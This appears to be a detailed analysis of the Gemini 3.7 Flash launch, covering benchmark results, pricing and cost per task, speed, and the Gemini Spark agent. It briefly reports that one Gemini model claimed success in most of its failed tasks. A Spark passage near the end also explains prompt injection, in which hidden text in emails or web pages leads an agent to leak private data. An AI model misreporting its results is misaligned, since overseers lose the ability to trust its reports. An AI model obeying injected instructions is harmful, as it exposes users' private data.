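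The testers warned readers to treat the scores as 21 observations, with about 5 points of noise in either direction. Three attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. 3.7 Flash could therefore rank slightly above Luna or slightly below GLM 5.2, which scored 67%, but the gap to Opus 5 is too large for noise to explain.

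### Two trials on launch day

Programmers began trying the model within hours of its release. On the technology forum Hacker News, a user called jjcm gave it a picture of a website for a ramen restaurant and asked it to build the page, which tested Google's claim that the model follows a reference design closely. jjcm chose a design that is hard to reproduce in a browser, with diagonally cut buttons, angular patterns and a mix of photographs and drawn graphics.

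Gemini finished in about seven minutes. The tester thought the result was good for a model at its price but preferred Opus 5's page, and was surprised at how well Grok 4.6 did. One reader found Opus's buttons and scrolling menu much more like a real website, while another saw little difference apart from the pictures of food. A third reported that Gemini's page was less broken than Opus's in Safari.

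The trial's design makes its result hard to interpret. Gemini and Opus ran in the same harness, OpenCode, but Grok ran in Cursor's. The instructions also required each model to have new pictures made for the page, so readers were partly judging a separate image generator. Each model produced only one page. In a single comparison, one of two equally good models would still win, and even the 57% advantage from Code Arena would often fail to show up.

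In the same thread, the programmer Simon Willison described his usual test, which asks a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes shapes in code. At the default level, 3.7 Flash produced what Willison called an ambitious pelican on a flawed bicycle. Further attempts at the high and medium levels produced pelicans he considered excellent.

Then another reader pointed out that the pelicans, which Willison had viewed in Safari, were missing in Chrome and Firefox. His best guess was that the code contained an empty filter, which Safari ignored but which made the other browsers drop the bird. A single drawing is very weak evidence of how often 3.7 Flash makes this sort of mistake, but it's a good reason to test the model's web pages in more than one browser.

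## Office work, computer use and reasoning: where it gained and where it did not

Outside coding, Gemini 3.7 Flash also improved on 3.6 Flash in almost every test that Google reported. It was strongest at jobs with a definite right answer, such as updating the correct customer record. It was weaker at producing the finished reports and presentations that make up much of office work. Google DeepMind's model card has four tests of business work:

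| Benchmark | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, private set | 30.4% | 17.0% | 10.7% | 23.6% | no figure |
| GDP.pdf | 34.0% | 22.0% | 28.0% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Harvey LAB-AA | 90.7% | 85.1% | 90.1% | 85.2% | no figure |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1525 | 1422 | 1598 | 1578 | 1628 |

The percentages can't be compared across rows. AutomationBench, where the model scored 30.4%, gives credit only for whole jobs, while the 90.7% score on legal work almost certainly counts small parts of jobs.

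### AutomationBench: one set of tasks, two scores

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. Shepard and Salimans (2026) explain in *AutomationBench* that real business workflows require an agent to work across several applications, find the right commands for each by itself, and follow company policy.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an example task, which the agent must complete without asking anyone for help. The agent gets a message that the Meridian Corp deal has closed, with instructions to mark it as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three deals with nearly identical names. The spreadsheets list both old and new values for the exchange rate and the customer's tier. The rules on whom to notify are in an email that the agent has to find. They require an extra notice if the customer has a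 serious support case open, and Meridian has one, filed under its parent company.

When the agent stops, a program runs six checks. Three confirm that the agent marked the right deal as won, sent the executive team the correct details (€120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000), and notified the support team. The other three confirm that it did not send the notice to the wrong teams.

Zapier counts a task as complete only if every check succeeds. 3.7 Flash completed about 200 of the 657 private tasks, compared with about 112 for 3.6 Flash. Zapier reports that repeated runs typically differ by no more than 1%, so variation between runs does not explain the gain. The score put 3.7 Flash first on the leaderboard, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, according to The Aggregate Digest's *A Flash model just landed at #3* (2026).

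Artificial Analysis published a much higher score, 62.7%, under the similar name AutomationBench-AA. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) shows that the tasks are the same private set, but the scoring rule is different. An agent gets zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved. If an agent handles the Meridian deal correctly but misses the support case, it gets two thirds from Artificial Analysis and zero from Zapier. If it also emails a wrong team, it gets zero from both.

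A fully completed task earns 100% under either rule. If the model did equally well in both runs, completed tasks account for about 30 of the 62.7 points and partly finished tasks for the other 32. The higher score is useful for comparing models, and 3.7 Flash also had a clear lead on it, ahead of Kimi K3 (53%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (51.2%). The 30.4% score, which counts only completed tasks, is more useful to a business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

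Unfinished work is also easy to overlook. In an analysis of older models, Zapier found that in 91% of one Gemini model's failures, the agent reported success when the records were wrong. Zapier has not published a comparable figure for 3.7 Flash.

### Long documents and legal work

GDP.pdf tests whether a model can answer a professional's question about a long PDF. It has 100 questions from ten fields, with 4,592 pages of documents and 1,275 grading criteria, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. That is about 13 criteria per question, and an answer that misses any of them fails.

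Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives an example of how strict the grading is. One question concerns which types of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders, are associated with mutations in a particular gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria, but its answer failed because it listed a related condition as a separate type.

Surge AI, which made the *GDP.pdf* benchmark, reports 23.8% for 3.7 Flash and 14% for 3.6 Flash, while Google reports 34.0% and 22.0%. The improvement is similar in both, at about 10 points in Surge AI's results and 12 in Google's. Both list Muse Spark 1.2 at 16%, so Google may have copied that figure from Surge AI and tested its own models in a more favorable setup. 3.7 Flash leads Muse Spark 1.2 by 18 points in Google's table but only about 8 in Surge AI's. Google's 34.0% also looks high compared with the scores of newer models.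 In late November, the best score in Artificial Analysis' version of the test was 33.4%, from Gemini 4 Neon.

Harvey LAB-AA results need even more careful reading. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, supplied 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. In a public example, the agent reviews the contracts of a company up for sale, looks for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and writes a report for the deal team. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives two results for each model. Claude Sonnet 5 met 90.1% of the individual criteria but met every criterion on only 5.0% of the tasks.

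Google's table lists 90.1% for Sonnet 5, which is the share of individual criteria it met, so the 90.7% for 3.7 Flash must be the same measure, although Google DeepMind doesn't label it that way. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 each met about 91% of the criteria but fully completed 7.5% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, fully completed 14.2%. Gemini 3.7 Flash probably met every requirement on fewer than one legal task in ten.

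The criteria also don't reliably catch invented facts. Artificial Analysis later added a check for them because Harvey's studies found that invented facts strongly affect which work lawyers prefer. Its revised *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* ranks Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.3 tenth. The model met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other in the top 15, but averaged 1.68 serious fabrications per task.

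### Getting the same answer five times

Some of the best evidence for 3.7 Flash comes from AA-AnalystAgent, a test that isn't in Google's table. Artificial Analysis launched it three days before the model came out. It has 80 questions that an analyst might answer from spreadsheets and documents, such as budgets, trade statistics and financial models. Each model attempts every question five times.

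The main score, pass^5, is the share of questions that a model gets right on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) explains that if an answer is only sometimes right, someone still has to check it, which is work the agent was supposed to save.

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 60% (48 of the 80 questions), the highest of any model at the time, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (54%) and Claude Fable 5 (49%). Its lead over Opus 5 is five questions, so it could easily change with a different set of questions.

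The model's average success rate on a single attempt was 70.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row would be

0.705 × 0.705 × 0.705 × 0.705 × 0.705 ≈ 0.174

The model would then have solved about 14 questions on all five attempts, but it solved 48. Those 48 account for 240 of its roughly 282 correct answers, leaving about 42 correct answers in 160 attempts at the other 32 questions. So for most questions, the model either had a dependable method or usually failed.

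The older Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less consistent. It averaged 64% on a single attempt, not far below 3.7 Flash, but only 41% on all five attempts. For repetitive analysis, 3.7 Flash is therefore a bigger improvement than the average scores suggest.

### Reports, spreadsheets and presentations

The model did worse when it had to produce files for others to read. The GDPval-AA v2 benchmark uses OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations and calculates Elo scores from blind comparisons by AI judges.

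Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 103 points higher than 3.6 Flash, so by the formula in the coding section, judges should prefer its work about 64% of the time. But it trailed all three rivals in Google's table. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 also led it by 103 points, and its expected win rate was about 40% against Sonnet 5 and 42% against Terra.

Artificial Analysis set the scale so that human experts' work scores about 1000, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru. All of these models score far above that. But AI models do the judging, so the ratings show how the models rank more reliably than whether a client would prefer their work to an expert's.

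AA-Briefcase is closer to a long project in a real company. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects of several weeks each, with 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 source files, including thousands of emails and Slack messages that sometimes contradict each other. The agent has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations. The rating combines a checklist for correctness with comparisons of the analysis and of how the work is presented.

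On this test, 3.7 Flash scored 1132, 169 points more than 3.6 Flash. That large gain only brought it level with MiniMax-M3, an open-weight Chinese model that had been 240 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Artificial Analysis had already noted that Google's models did worse on this test than their general ability would suggest. One possible reason is that they rarely looked at their own work. Claude Fable 5 viewed its finished pages or slides about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once in ten tasks. There is no published figure for 3.7 Flash, so users who ask it for a presentation might want to tell it to inspect the slides before finishing.

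### Computer use and general agent work

Three other tests in the card measure how well agents carry out long tasks on a computer. Google reported no scores for Muse Spark 1.2 on any of them.

| Benchmark | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-2.0 | 47.9% | 33.8% | no figure | 50.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 14.9% | 5.4% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Agent's Last Exam | 26.3% | 24.2% | 33.3% | 28.0% |

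OSWorld-2.0 tests how well an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 47.9%, up from 33.8% for 3.6 Flash, which is one of the largest gains in the model card. In July, Google DeepMind reported 83.0% for 3.6 Flash on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier and much easier version of the test, so the new model's lower figure does not represent a decline.

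Terminal-Bench 3.0 is also much harder than version 2.1, on which 3.7 Flash scored 85.8%. On version 3.0, 3.7 Flash nearly tripled its predecessor's score but still failed about six tasks in seven. Terra scored clearly higher, and Sonnet 5 scored about the same as 3.7 Flash.

On Agent's Last Exam, which includes desktop tasks with images, 3.7 Flash gained only 2 points and scored 7 points below Sonnet 5. Its larger gain on OSWorld-2.0 therefore doesn't extend to every kind of desktop work.

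The Aggregate Digest, which combines results from many leaderboards, reached a similar view the day after the launch. It ranked 3.7 Flash third among all models but attributed the rank to results on long inputs and images rather than "sustained agentic work". The model fell furthest below expectations on Agent Arena, in measures that included recovery from command-line problems and how well users could steer it, areas where Google had claimed improvements.

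This criticism is milder than it sounds, because people were judging 3.7 Flash as the third-ranked model in the world. It could fall short of that standard and still be better than 3.6 Flash. The ranking was based on 65 leaderboards, compared with 220 for Opus 5, so the model may not have deserved to rank that high.

### Reasoning, science and long inputs

Google had promised better reasoning in finance, law and the biosciences. The remaining tests cover biology, general knowledge, charts, video and recall:

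| Benchmark | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, solvable by humans | 87.1% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| BioMysteryBench, difficult for humans | 43.5% | 41.2% | 34.1% | 49.4% |
| LABBench2 | 82.1% | 76.1% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| HLE-Verified | 53.6% | 51.2% | 31.0% | 51.1% |
| LVBench | 85.4% | 84.2% | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| CharXiv, no tools | 84.5% | 85.2% | 77.0% | 85.9% |
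| CharXiv, with tools | 88.7% | 89.4% | 88.3% | no figure |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | 97.0% | 91.8% | 81.5% | 93.5% |

The biology results support Google's claim for ordinary research problems, where 3.7 Flash gained about 6 points on two tests. It gained only 2 points on problems that are difficult for humans. The card has no finance test. The closest evidence is from Artificial Analysis, where 3.7 Flash did well on AA-AnalystAgent, which includes financial models, and gained 3 points on a test of customer support at a bank.

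Elsewhere, the model's scores barely changed. They rose by 2.4 points on HLE-Verified, a set of very hard academic questions, and by 1.2 on LVBench, which tests understanding of long videos. On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, the score fell by 0.7 points both with and without tools. A drop that small could be chance, but the model clearly didn't get better at reading charts. The largest gains came in planning and using tools, and the smallest in knowledge and perception, which fits the theory that Google changed only the later stage of training.

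Recall over long inputs is an exception. In this version of MRCR, Google's own test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. The new model closed almost two thirds of the gap between its predecessor's score and a perfect score. This should help with long agent tasks, where the record of the work keeps growing.

But the score covers inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of what the model accepts. At the full million tokens, 3.6 Flash scored only 54.0%, according to a result Google DeepMind published in July. The card for 3.7 Flash has no figure for that length. Until someone publishes one, it would be risky to assume that the model can find a detail anywhere in a million tokens.

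### The tally against the rivals

SiliconANGLE's count of nine wins over both Sonnet 5 and Terra is correct. The card lists 18 benchmarks but 20 sets of scores, because CharXiv and BioMysteryBench each have two. All three models have scores in 18 of the 20 sets. Of those 18, Gemini 3.7 Flash beat both rivals in nine, beat one of them in seven, and lost to both in two (GDPval-AA v2 and Agent's Last Exam).

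Counting the rivals separately is more informative:

| Opponent | Sets with both scores | 3.7 Flash ahead | 3.7 Flash behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

By number of benchmarks won, the model was well ahead of Sonnet 5 and about level with Terra. This count is rough, since a lead of less than a point counts as much as a lead of 16. On three of the nine benchmarks where the model beat both rivals (FrontierCode, Harvey LAB-AA and LABBench2), it led the closer one by less than a point. GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench 2.1 also count twice, because they are included in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of many tests that is itself one of the 18 benchmarks.

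Google also chose the tests and the rival models. Between July and August, it dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test on which 3.6 Flash had trailed all three outside rivals. But it also dropped OSWorld-Verified, on which 3.6 Flash had the best score in the table, and kept GDPval-AA v2, where its models looked weakest, so the changes didn't only remove bad results. In the text of the launch post, however, Google cited only GDP.pdf and AutomationBench as evidence of better office work, and 3.7 Flash had the highest score in the table on both.

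The rivals' scores can change too. Google reported 71.6% on MRCR for Sonnet 5 in July and 81.5% in August, without explaining the difference. Google stated in its methodology document for 3.5 Flash that it ran this test itself for every model. If that was still true, a change in its own setup probably moved Sonnet 5's score by about 10 points, more than most of the leads in the table.

Google's choice of competing models also affected how 3.7 Flash compared. Its July table included Grok 4.5, but its August table had no Grok model, although Grok 4.6 was available by launch day. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index and 3.7 Flash scored 56, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6*.

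The score of 56 is for the high thinking level. Artificial Analysis measured 53 at medium, the default, and 51 at low. Google's table gives 52 for 3.6 Flash, so much of the improvement on this index depends on choosing the high setting. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Gemini 3.7 Flash (High)* now gives a score of 39 because the company has changed the tests that make up the index. The old and new scores are not comparable.

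## The price per token and the cost of a finished task

Until December 31, 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. On January 1, 2027, both prices double, to $1.50 and $7.50. Google's launch post called the introductory price "half the original 3.6 Flash cost", which is accurate because Gemini 3.6 Flash launched on July 21 at $1.50 and $7.50. But Google DeepMind's model card for 3.7 Flash lists both models at the same introductory price, with the same end date, so a developer who switched from 3.6 to 3.7 at these rates saved nothing per token. Because 3.7 Flash also uses more tokens to finish a task, the developer's bill probably went up, by something like 40%.

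### Token prices, then and now

Per token, 3.7 Flash was the cheapest model in Google's comparison:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, through December 31, 2026 | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, from January 1, 2027 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $12.00 |

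Constellation Research, an analyst firm, considered price the most important part of the launch because businesses had become alarmed about their AI budgets. But Google's price advantage over Meta depends on the discount, since 3.7 Flash at its standard price costs more for both input and output than Muse Spark 1.2 did in August.

According to Google's price list for the Gemini API, jobs sent through the Batch or Flex services cost half the standard rate, and priority service costs 1.8 times the standard rate. A free tier offers limited access, but Google uses what people send through it to improve its products. The price per token for 3.7 Flash is the same however long the request is, while the input price for Gemini 3.1 Pro doubles from $2 to $4 once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens.

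The discount came after a steep rise in the price of Flash models:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, at launch | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, introductory | $0.75 | $3.75 |

These prices are for text, and audio costs more with the two oldest models. Between 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the input price rose fivefold and the output price more than tripled. Even with the discount, 3.7 Flash costs more than 3 Flash did. At its standard price, it costs three times as much for input and two and a half times as much for output.

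Some customers left as prices rose. A Hacker News user called sireat described running a few billion tokens through Flash models up to version 2.5, then giving up on Gemini when the price went up with version 3. Sireat found the newer models too expensive for simple jobs such as sorting texts or reading words from images. These jobs gain least from a smarter model, so a better score on a coding benchmark does little to justify the higher price.

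### What one coding session costs

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, cost less per token than 3.1 Pro, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost more to run through the firm's set of tests. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that the Flash name no longer implied a clear cost advantage for agents.

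Customers running agents also pay for the same input repeatedly, since the software resends the record of the work with every request. Google offers caching, which stores processed input and cuts its price by 90% when the same text is sent again. Cached input for 3.7 Flash costs $0.075 per million tokens until the end of the year and $0.15 after that.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 40 requests. The first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each round, the model writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and the tools return 1,500 tokens of file contents or test results. The record therefore grows by 2,500 tokens between one request and the next. If caching works perfectly, the bill looks like this:

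| Type of token | Number | Cost in 2026 | Cost from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 117,500 | $0.09 | $0.18 |
| Cached input | 2,632,500 | $0.20 | $0.39 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Total | 2,790,000 | $0.44 | $0.87 |

The new input is the first 20,000 tokens plus 39 additions of 2,500 tokens each. The cached input is everything the model rereads: 20,000 tokens in the second request, 22,500 in the third, and so on up to 115,000 in the last. Google also charges $0.50 per million tokens per hour for storing a cache, which would add less than a cent to a ten-minute session.

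Without caching, the same session would cost about $2.21, five times as much. A developer could lose most of the discount if their software keeps changing the start of the record, for example by inserting the current time, because the new request would no longer match the stored one.

The cost also depends heavily on the number of rounds. If the agent finished in 20 rounds instead of 40, the bill would fall by more than half, to about $0.19, because the agent rereads the longest records in the later rounds. If Google's claim that 3.7 Flash needs fewer retries is true, the savings could be significant. But the claimed extra effort in planning and tool calls would raise the cost, and only measurements on whole tasks can show which effect is larger.

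### Cost per task on the Intelligence Index

The best measurements come from Artificial Analysis, which reports what each model costs to run on its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Terra* lists the nine tests that made up the index at the time:

- GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are the agent tests described earlier, and τ³-Banking tests agents on customer support at a bank.
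- Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and CritPt ask hard academic questions, with CritPt devoted to physics.
- SciCode tests scientific programming.
- AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and how often a model makes things up.
- AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents.

The index is a weighted average of the nine results. For each test, the firm divides the total price of the tokens a model used, including cached input and reasoning, by the number of tasks. It then averages these nine costs with the same weights as the index to get the cost per task. The tasks range from a single exam question to a long session in a terminal, so a company's own costs could be much higher or lower.

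At launch, Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.40 per task for 3.7 Flash at the high thinking level and called this 30% lower than 3.6 Flash. If $0.40 is 30% lower, 3.6 Flash must have cost about $0.57:

0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

The firm doesn't specify which price it used for 3.6 Flash, but it was fairly clearly the standard one. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reported a cost of $0.50 per task in July, when only the standard price existed. If the $0.57 were a discounted figure, the same work at the standard price would have cost $1.14, more than twice the July measurement. The comparison must therefore set the new model's discounted price against the old model's full price. The difference between $0.50 and $0.57 may come from a change to the tests, since the index score for 3.6 Flash also rose from 50 in July to 52 in August.

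Gemini 3.6 Flash would have cost about $0.29 per task with the discount it actually had. That makes Gemini 3.7 Flash, at $0.40, about 40% more expensive rather than 30% cheaper.

The 40% increase is an estimate. With the July measurement, 3.6 Flash would cost $0.25 per task at the discounted rate, and the increase would be 60%. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported a cost of $0.24 for 3.8 Flash at its low level and again described this as 30% less than 3.6 Flash. That implies about $0.34 for 3.6 Flash, presumably with the discount this time, and an increase of only 17% for 3.7 Flash. In all three estimates, 3.7 Flash costs more per task than 3.6 Flash at equal token prices.

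The comparison with the rivals also changes when it counts whole tasks:

| Model and thinking level | Index score | Cost per task in 2026 | Cost per task at January 2027 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | $0.26 | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low | 51 | $0.16 | $0.32 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, high | 52 | about $0.29 | about $0.57 |
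| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 57 | $0.53 | $0.53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, xhigh | 57 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

The January figures double Google's costs and assume the rivals keep their prices. Terra charges 3.2 times as much as 3.7 Flash for output tokens, but an average task with Terra cost only about a third more. Muse Spark 1.2 matched 3.7 Flash on cost and scored a point higher. Once the discount ends, Google's model at the high level will cost about 50% more per task than Terra and twice as much as Muse Spark, for a slightly lower score.

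3.7 Flash looked better at medium, the default setting. Artificial Analysis placed it on the Pareto frontier for intelligence and cost, meaning that no other model it had tested scored higher at the same cost or less. That result also used the introductory price.

### Speed

Speed is 3.7 Flash's strongest selling point. Before the release, Artificial Analysis measured about 340 output tokens per second and an average of 1.7 minutes per task at the high level, which it described as 40% faster than Terra at its highest setting. No model was both smarter and faster. For a programmer waiting for an agent, a minute saved on each task may be worth more than a few cents.

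The new model was still slower per task than its predecessor, 3.6 Flash, which in July had taken 1.3 minutes per task while producing 304 tokens per second. It generated tokens faster but took longer to finish, so it must have generated more of them.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much more. If a model spends nearly all its time generating tokens, multiplying time by speed gives the number of tokens per task:

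- Gemini 3.6 Flash: 78 seconds × 304 ≈ 24,000 tokens
- Gemini 3.7 Flash: 102 seconds × 340 ≈ 35,000 tokens

This method seems to work well enough. It gives 12,600 tokens for 3.5 Flash-Lite, close to the 13,000 that Artificial Analysis reported. It gives about 37,000 for 3.7 Flash, based on the firm's September figures. That is nearly 50% more than 3.6 Flash writes, which fits the estimated 40% increase in cost. The increase more than cancels the 17% saving over 3.5 Flash that Google advertised in July.

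Customers may not get the speed measured at launch. By early September, Artificial Analysis recorded about 280 tokens per second and 2.2 minutes per task. The lower speed explains the longer time, since 37,000 tokens take 2.2 minutes at that rate. Heavier traffic after the public release could have caused the slowdown. 3.7 Flash was still much faster than Terra, which ran at 104 tokens per second and took 3.3 minutes per task.

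### A better model, or just more thinking?

A model that reasons for longer usually scores higher, so Google could have raised the scores simply by making 3.7 Flash think more. One can check this by comparing 3.7 Flash with 3.6 Flash at thinking levels where both cost the same to run. If longer reasoning explained the whole gain, 3.7 Flash should do no better.

Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better than 3.6 Flash for the money. At medium, it scored 53 for $0.26, while 3.6 Flash at high scored 52 for about $0.29 at the same token prices. The low level is stronger evidence that some of the improvement is in the model itself, because it scored 51, one point below 3.6 Flash, for a little over half the cost.

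At the high level, 3.7 Flash scores four points more than 3.6 Flash, but only one of those points is available at roughly 3.6 Flash's cost per task. The other three require the high level, which costs about 54% more than medium.

This test has three weaknesses. Artificial Analysis's pages compare 3.6 Flash only at its high level, and that model might have scored almost as well at medium for less money. A one-point difference on the index is very small. The index also leaves out DeepSWE and AutomationBench, where Google reported its most impressive gains, so a team that uses 3.7 Flash for large coding jobs may get more for its money than the index indicates.

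3.7 Flash at medium is a good first choice for anyone moving from 3.6 Flash at high. It should deliver about the same quality for about the same cost, and tasks that fail can be retried at high.

### The price increase in January

On launch day, Simon Willison called the introductory pricing "really weird" on Hacker News. Google had announced that the price would double at the end of December, but Willison doubted that anyone would expect to be using the model by then, when 3.6 Flash had lasted only three weeks. (The day after the launch, Willison (2026) withdrew his criticism of the model's pelican drawings, described in the coding section. A bug in his own display tool had hidden the birds in Chrome and Firefox, and the model's code was not to blame.)

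His prediction about the pace of releases was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on September 2, 20 days after 3.7, at the same introductory price. Artificial Analysis measured a score of 57 for $0.41 at the medium level, one point higher than 3.7 Flash at high for almost the same cost. At high, 3.8 Flash scored 59 but cost $0.58, because it used about 30% more output tokens and took more turns on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis now labels 3.7 Flash obsolete and suggests 3.8 Flash instead.

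By December, Google also offered Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in the Gemini 4 series. It costs $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, the same as 3.7 Flash will cost in January. Google gives Hydrogen a score of 54 on the Intelligence Index, according to a chart that Willison reproduced in November. 3.7 Flash scored 56 at launch but scores 39 on the revised version of the index. If Hydrogen's score also comes from the revised version, it is 15 points ahead, and there will be little reason to pay the same price for the older model.

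For simple work, some alternatives are even cheaper. Willison noted that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, one-fifteenth of 3.7 Flash's January price. Google's own 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output, and Google has not announced a price increase for it.

At the end of November, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* still listed the higher prices from January 1 for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. (Google Cloud gives the discount as credits worth 50% of a customer's net spending on the models.) Upgrading from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash therefore brings a better model but doesn't avoid the doubling in price. Google also launched Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon at half price until November 30.

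Willison's objection also relies on customers being able to switch models easily. A hobbyist can, but a company with a tested agent has to recheck its instructions, tool calls and results before changing models. Some companies will probably stay on 3.7 Flash into January and pay double. Switching from the high setting to medium would then reduce their cost per task from $0.80 to about $0.52, and switching to low would reduce it to about $0.32.

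## Use in Gemini Spark and Google Search's AI Mode

Consumers could use Gemini 3.7 Flash for free or through a subscription, rather than paying by the token. Google moved Gemini Spark, its personal agent, to the model on August 13 and added the model to AI Mode in Google Search the next day. Both required a subscription to Google AI Pro, at $20 a month in the United States, or Google AI Ultra, at $100 to $200, according to Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*. Google also added the model to the regular Gemini chat late on launch day.

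### How Gemini Spark works

A Gemini Spark user describes a goal, such as planning a business trip, and the agent works through the steps. Google introduced Spark in May in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Spark runs on Google's computers, so it keeps working after the user closes a laptop or locks a phone. It uses the same harness as Antigravity, Google's programming tool.

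Users can also set a schedule for Spark to start a task automatically at a fixed time or after an event, such as a flight delay. One of Google's examples is a monthly check of credit card statements for new or hidden subscription fees. Users can save instructions they often need, such as how to write their emails, as a "skill". Spark runs up to 15 tasks at once, and a scheduled task does not run if 15 others are already running when it comes due, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*.

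Spark can work on websites through two browsers. A remote browser on Google's computers can keep working while the user's device is off, but has to stop when a site requires a sign-in. Through the user's own copy of Chrome, Spark can reach every site the user is signed in to, as long as the device stays awake. Google added the Chrome connection on July 30, at first only in the United States. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) gives the example of researching flights and starting a booking. Spark hands the task back to the user at the payment step.

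### What Spark can reach, and when it asks

Spark is most closely tied to Google Workspace, the company's set of office applications. Once the user has connected Workspace, Google lists these actions:

| Application | Actions open to Spark |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Check availability, answer invitations, and create, move or cancel events |
| Gmail | Search and summarize messages, write drafts, reply, forward and apply labels |
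| Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides | Find, read, rename and delete files; create and edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations; read comments |
| Keep | Find notes and lists, and create private ones |
| Tasks | Find, add, change and delete reminders and tasks |

Google designed Spark to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending messages, changing the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms. Users must also approve every web browsing task and Spark's planned edits to shared documents. In Google Tasks, however, Spark can change or delete private tasks in bulk without asking.

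These confirmations offer limited protection. Google calls Spark "an experimental feature in early development" and says its safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks. It advises against scheduling anything sensitive, because a user who is offline when a schedule runs may not be able to stop a mistake in time. Workspace also has no general undo button, so the user has to follow a link in Spark's confirmation and reverse the change by hand.

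Prompt injection is harder to guard against. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Google's examples include an agent that posts private information from someone's emails on a public website. Spark limits its browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task, which helps, but an agent that reads a person's inbox will still read text from strangers. Willison (2026) worried about this the day after Google announced Spark, and hoped that Google had made the protection "bullet-proof", given how much sensitive data people were about to put through Spark.

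### What 3.7 Flash changed in Spark

By August 13, Spark was available to Pro and Ultra subscribers in over 160 countries. Google had expanded it in stages, most of which appear in Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026):

- In May, Google gave Spark to selected testers and planned to open it to Ultra subscribers in the United States the following week.
- On June 17, it started to open Spark in most other countries where the Gemini app is available.
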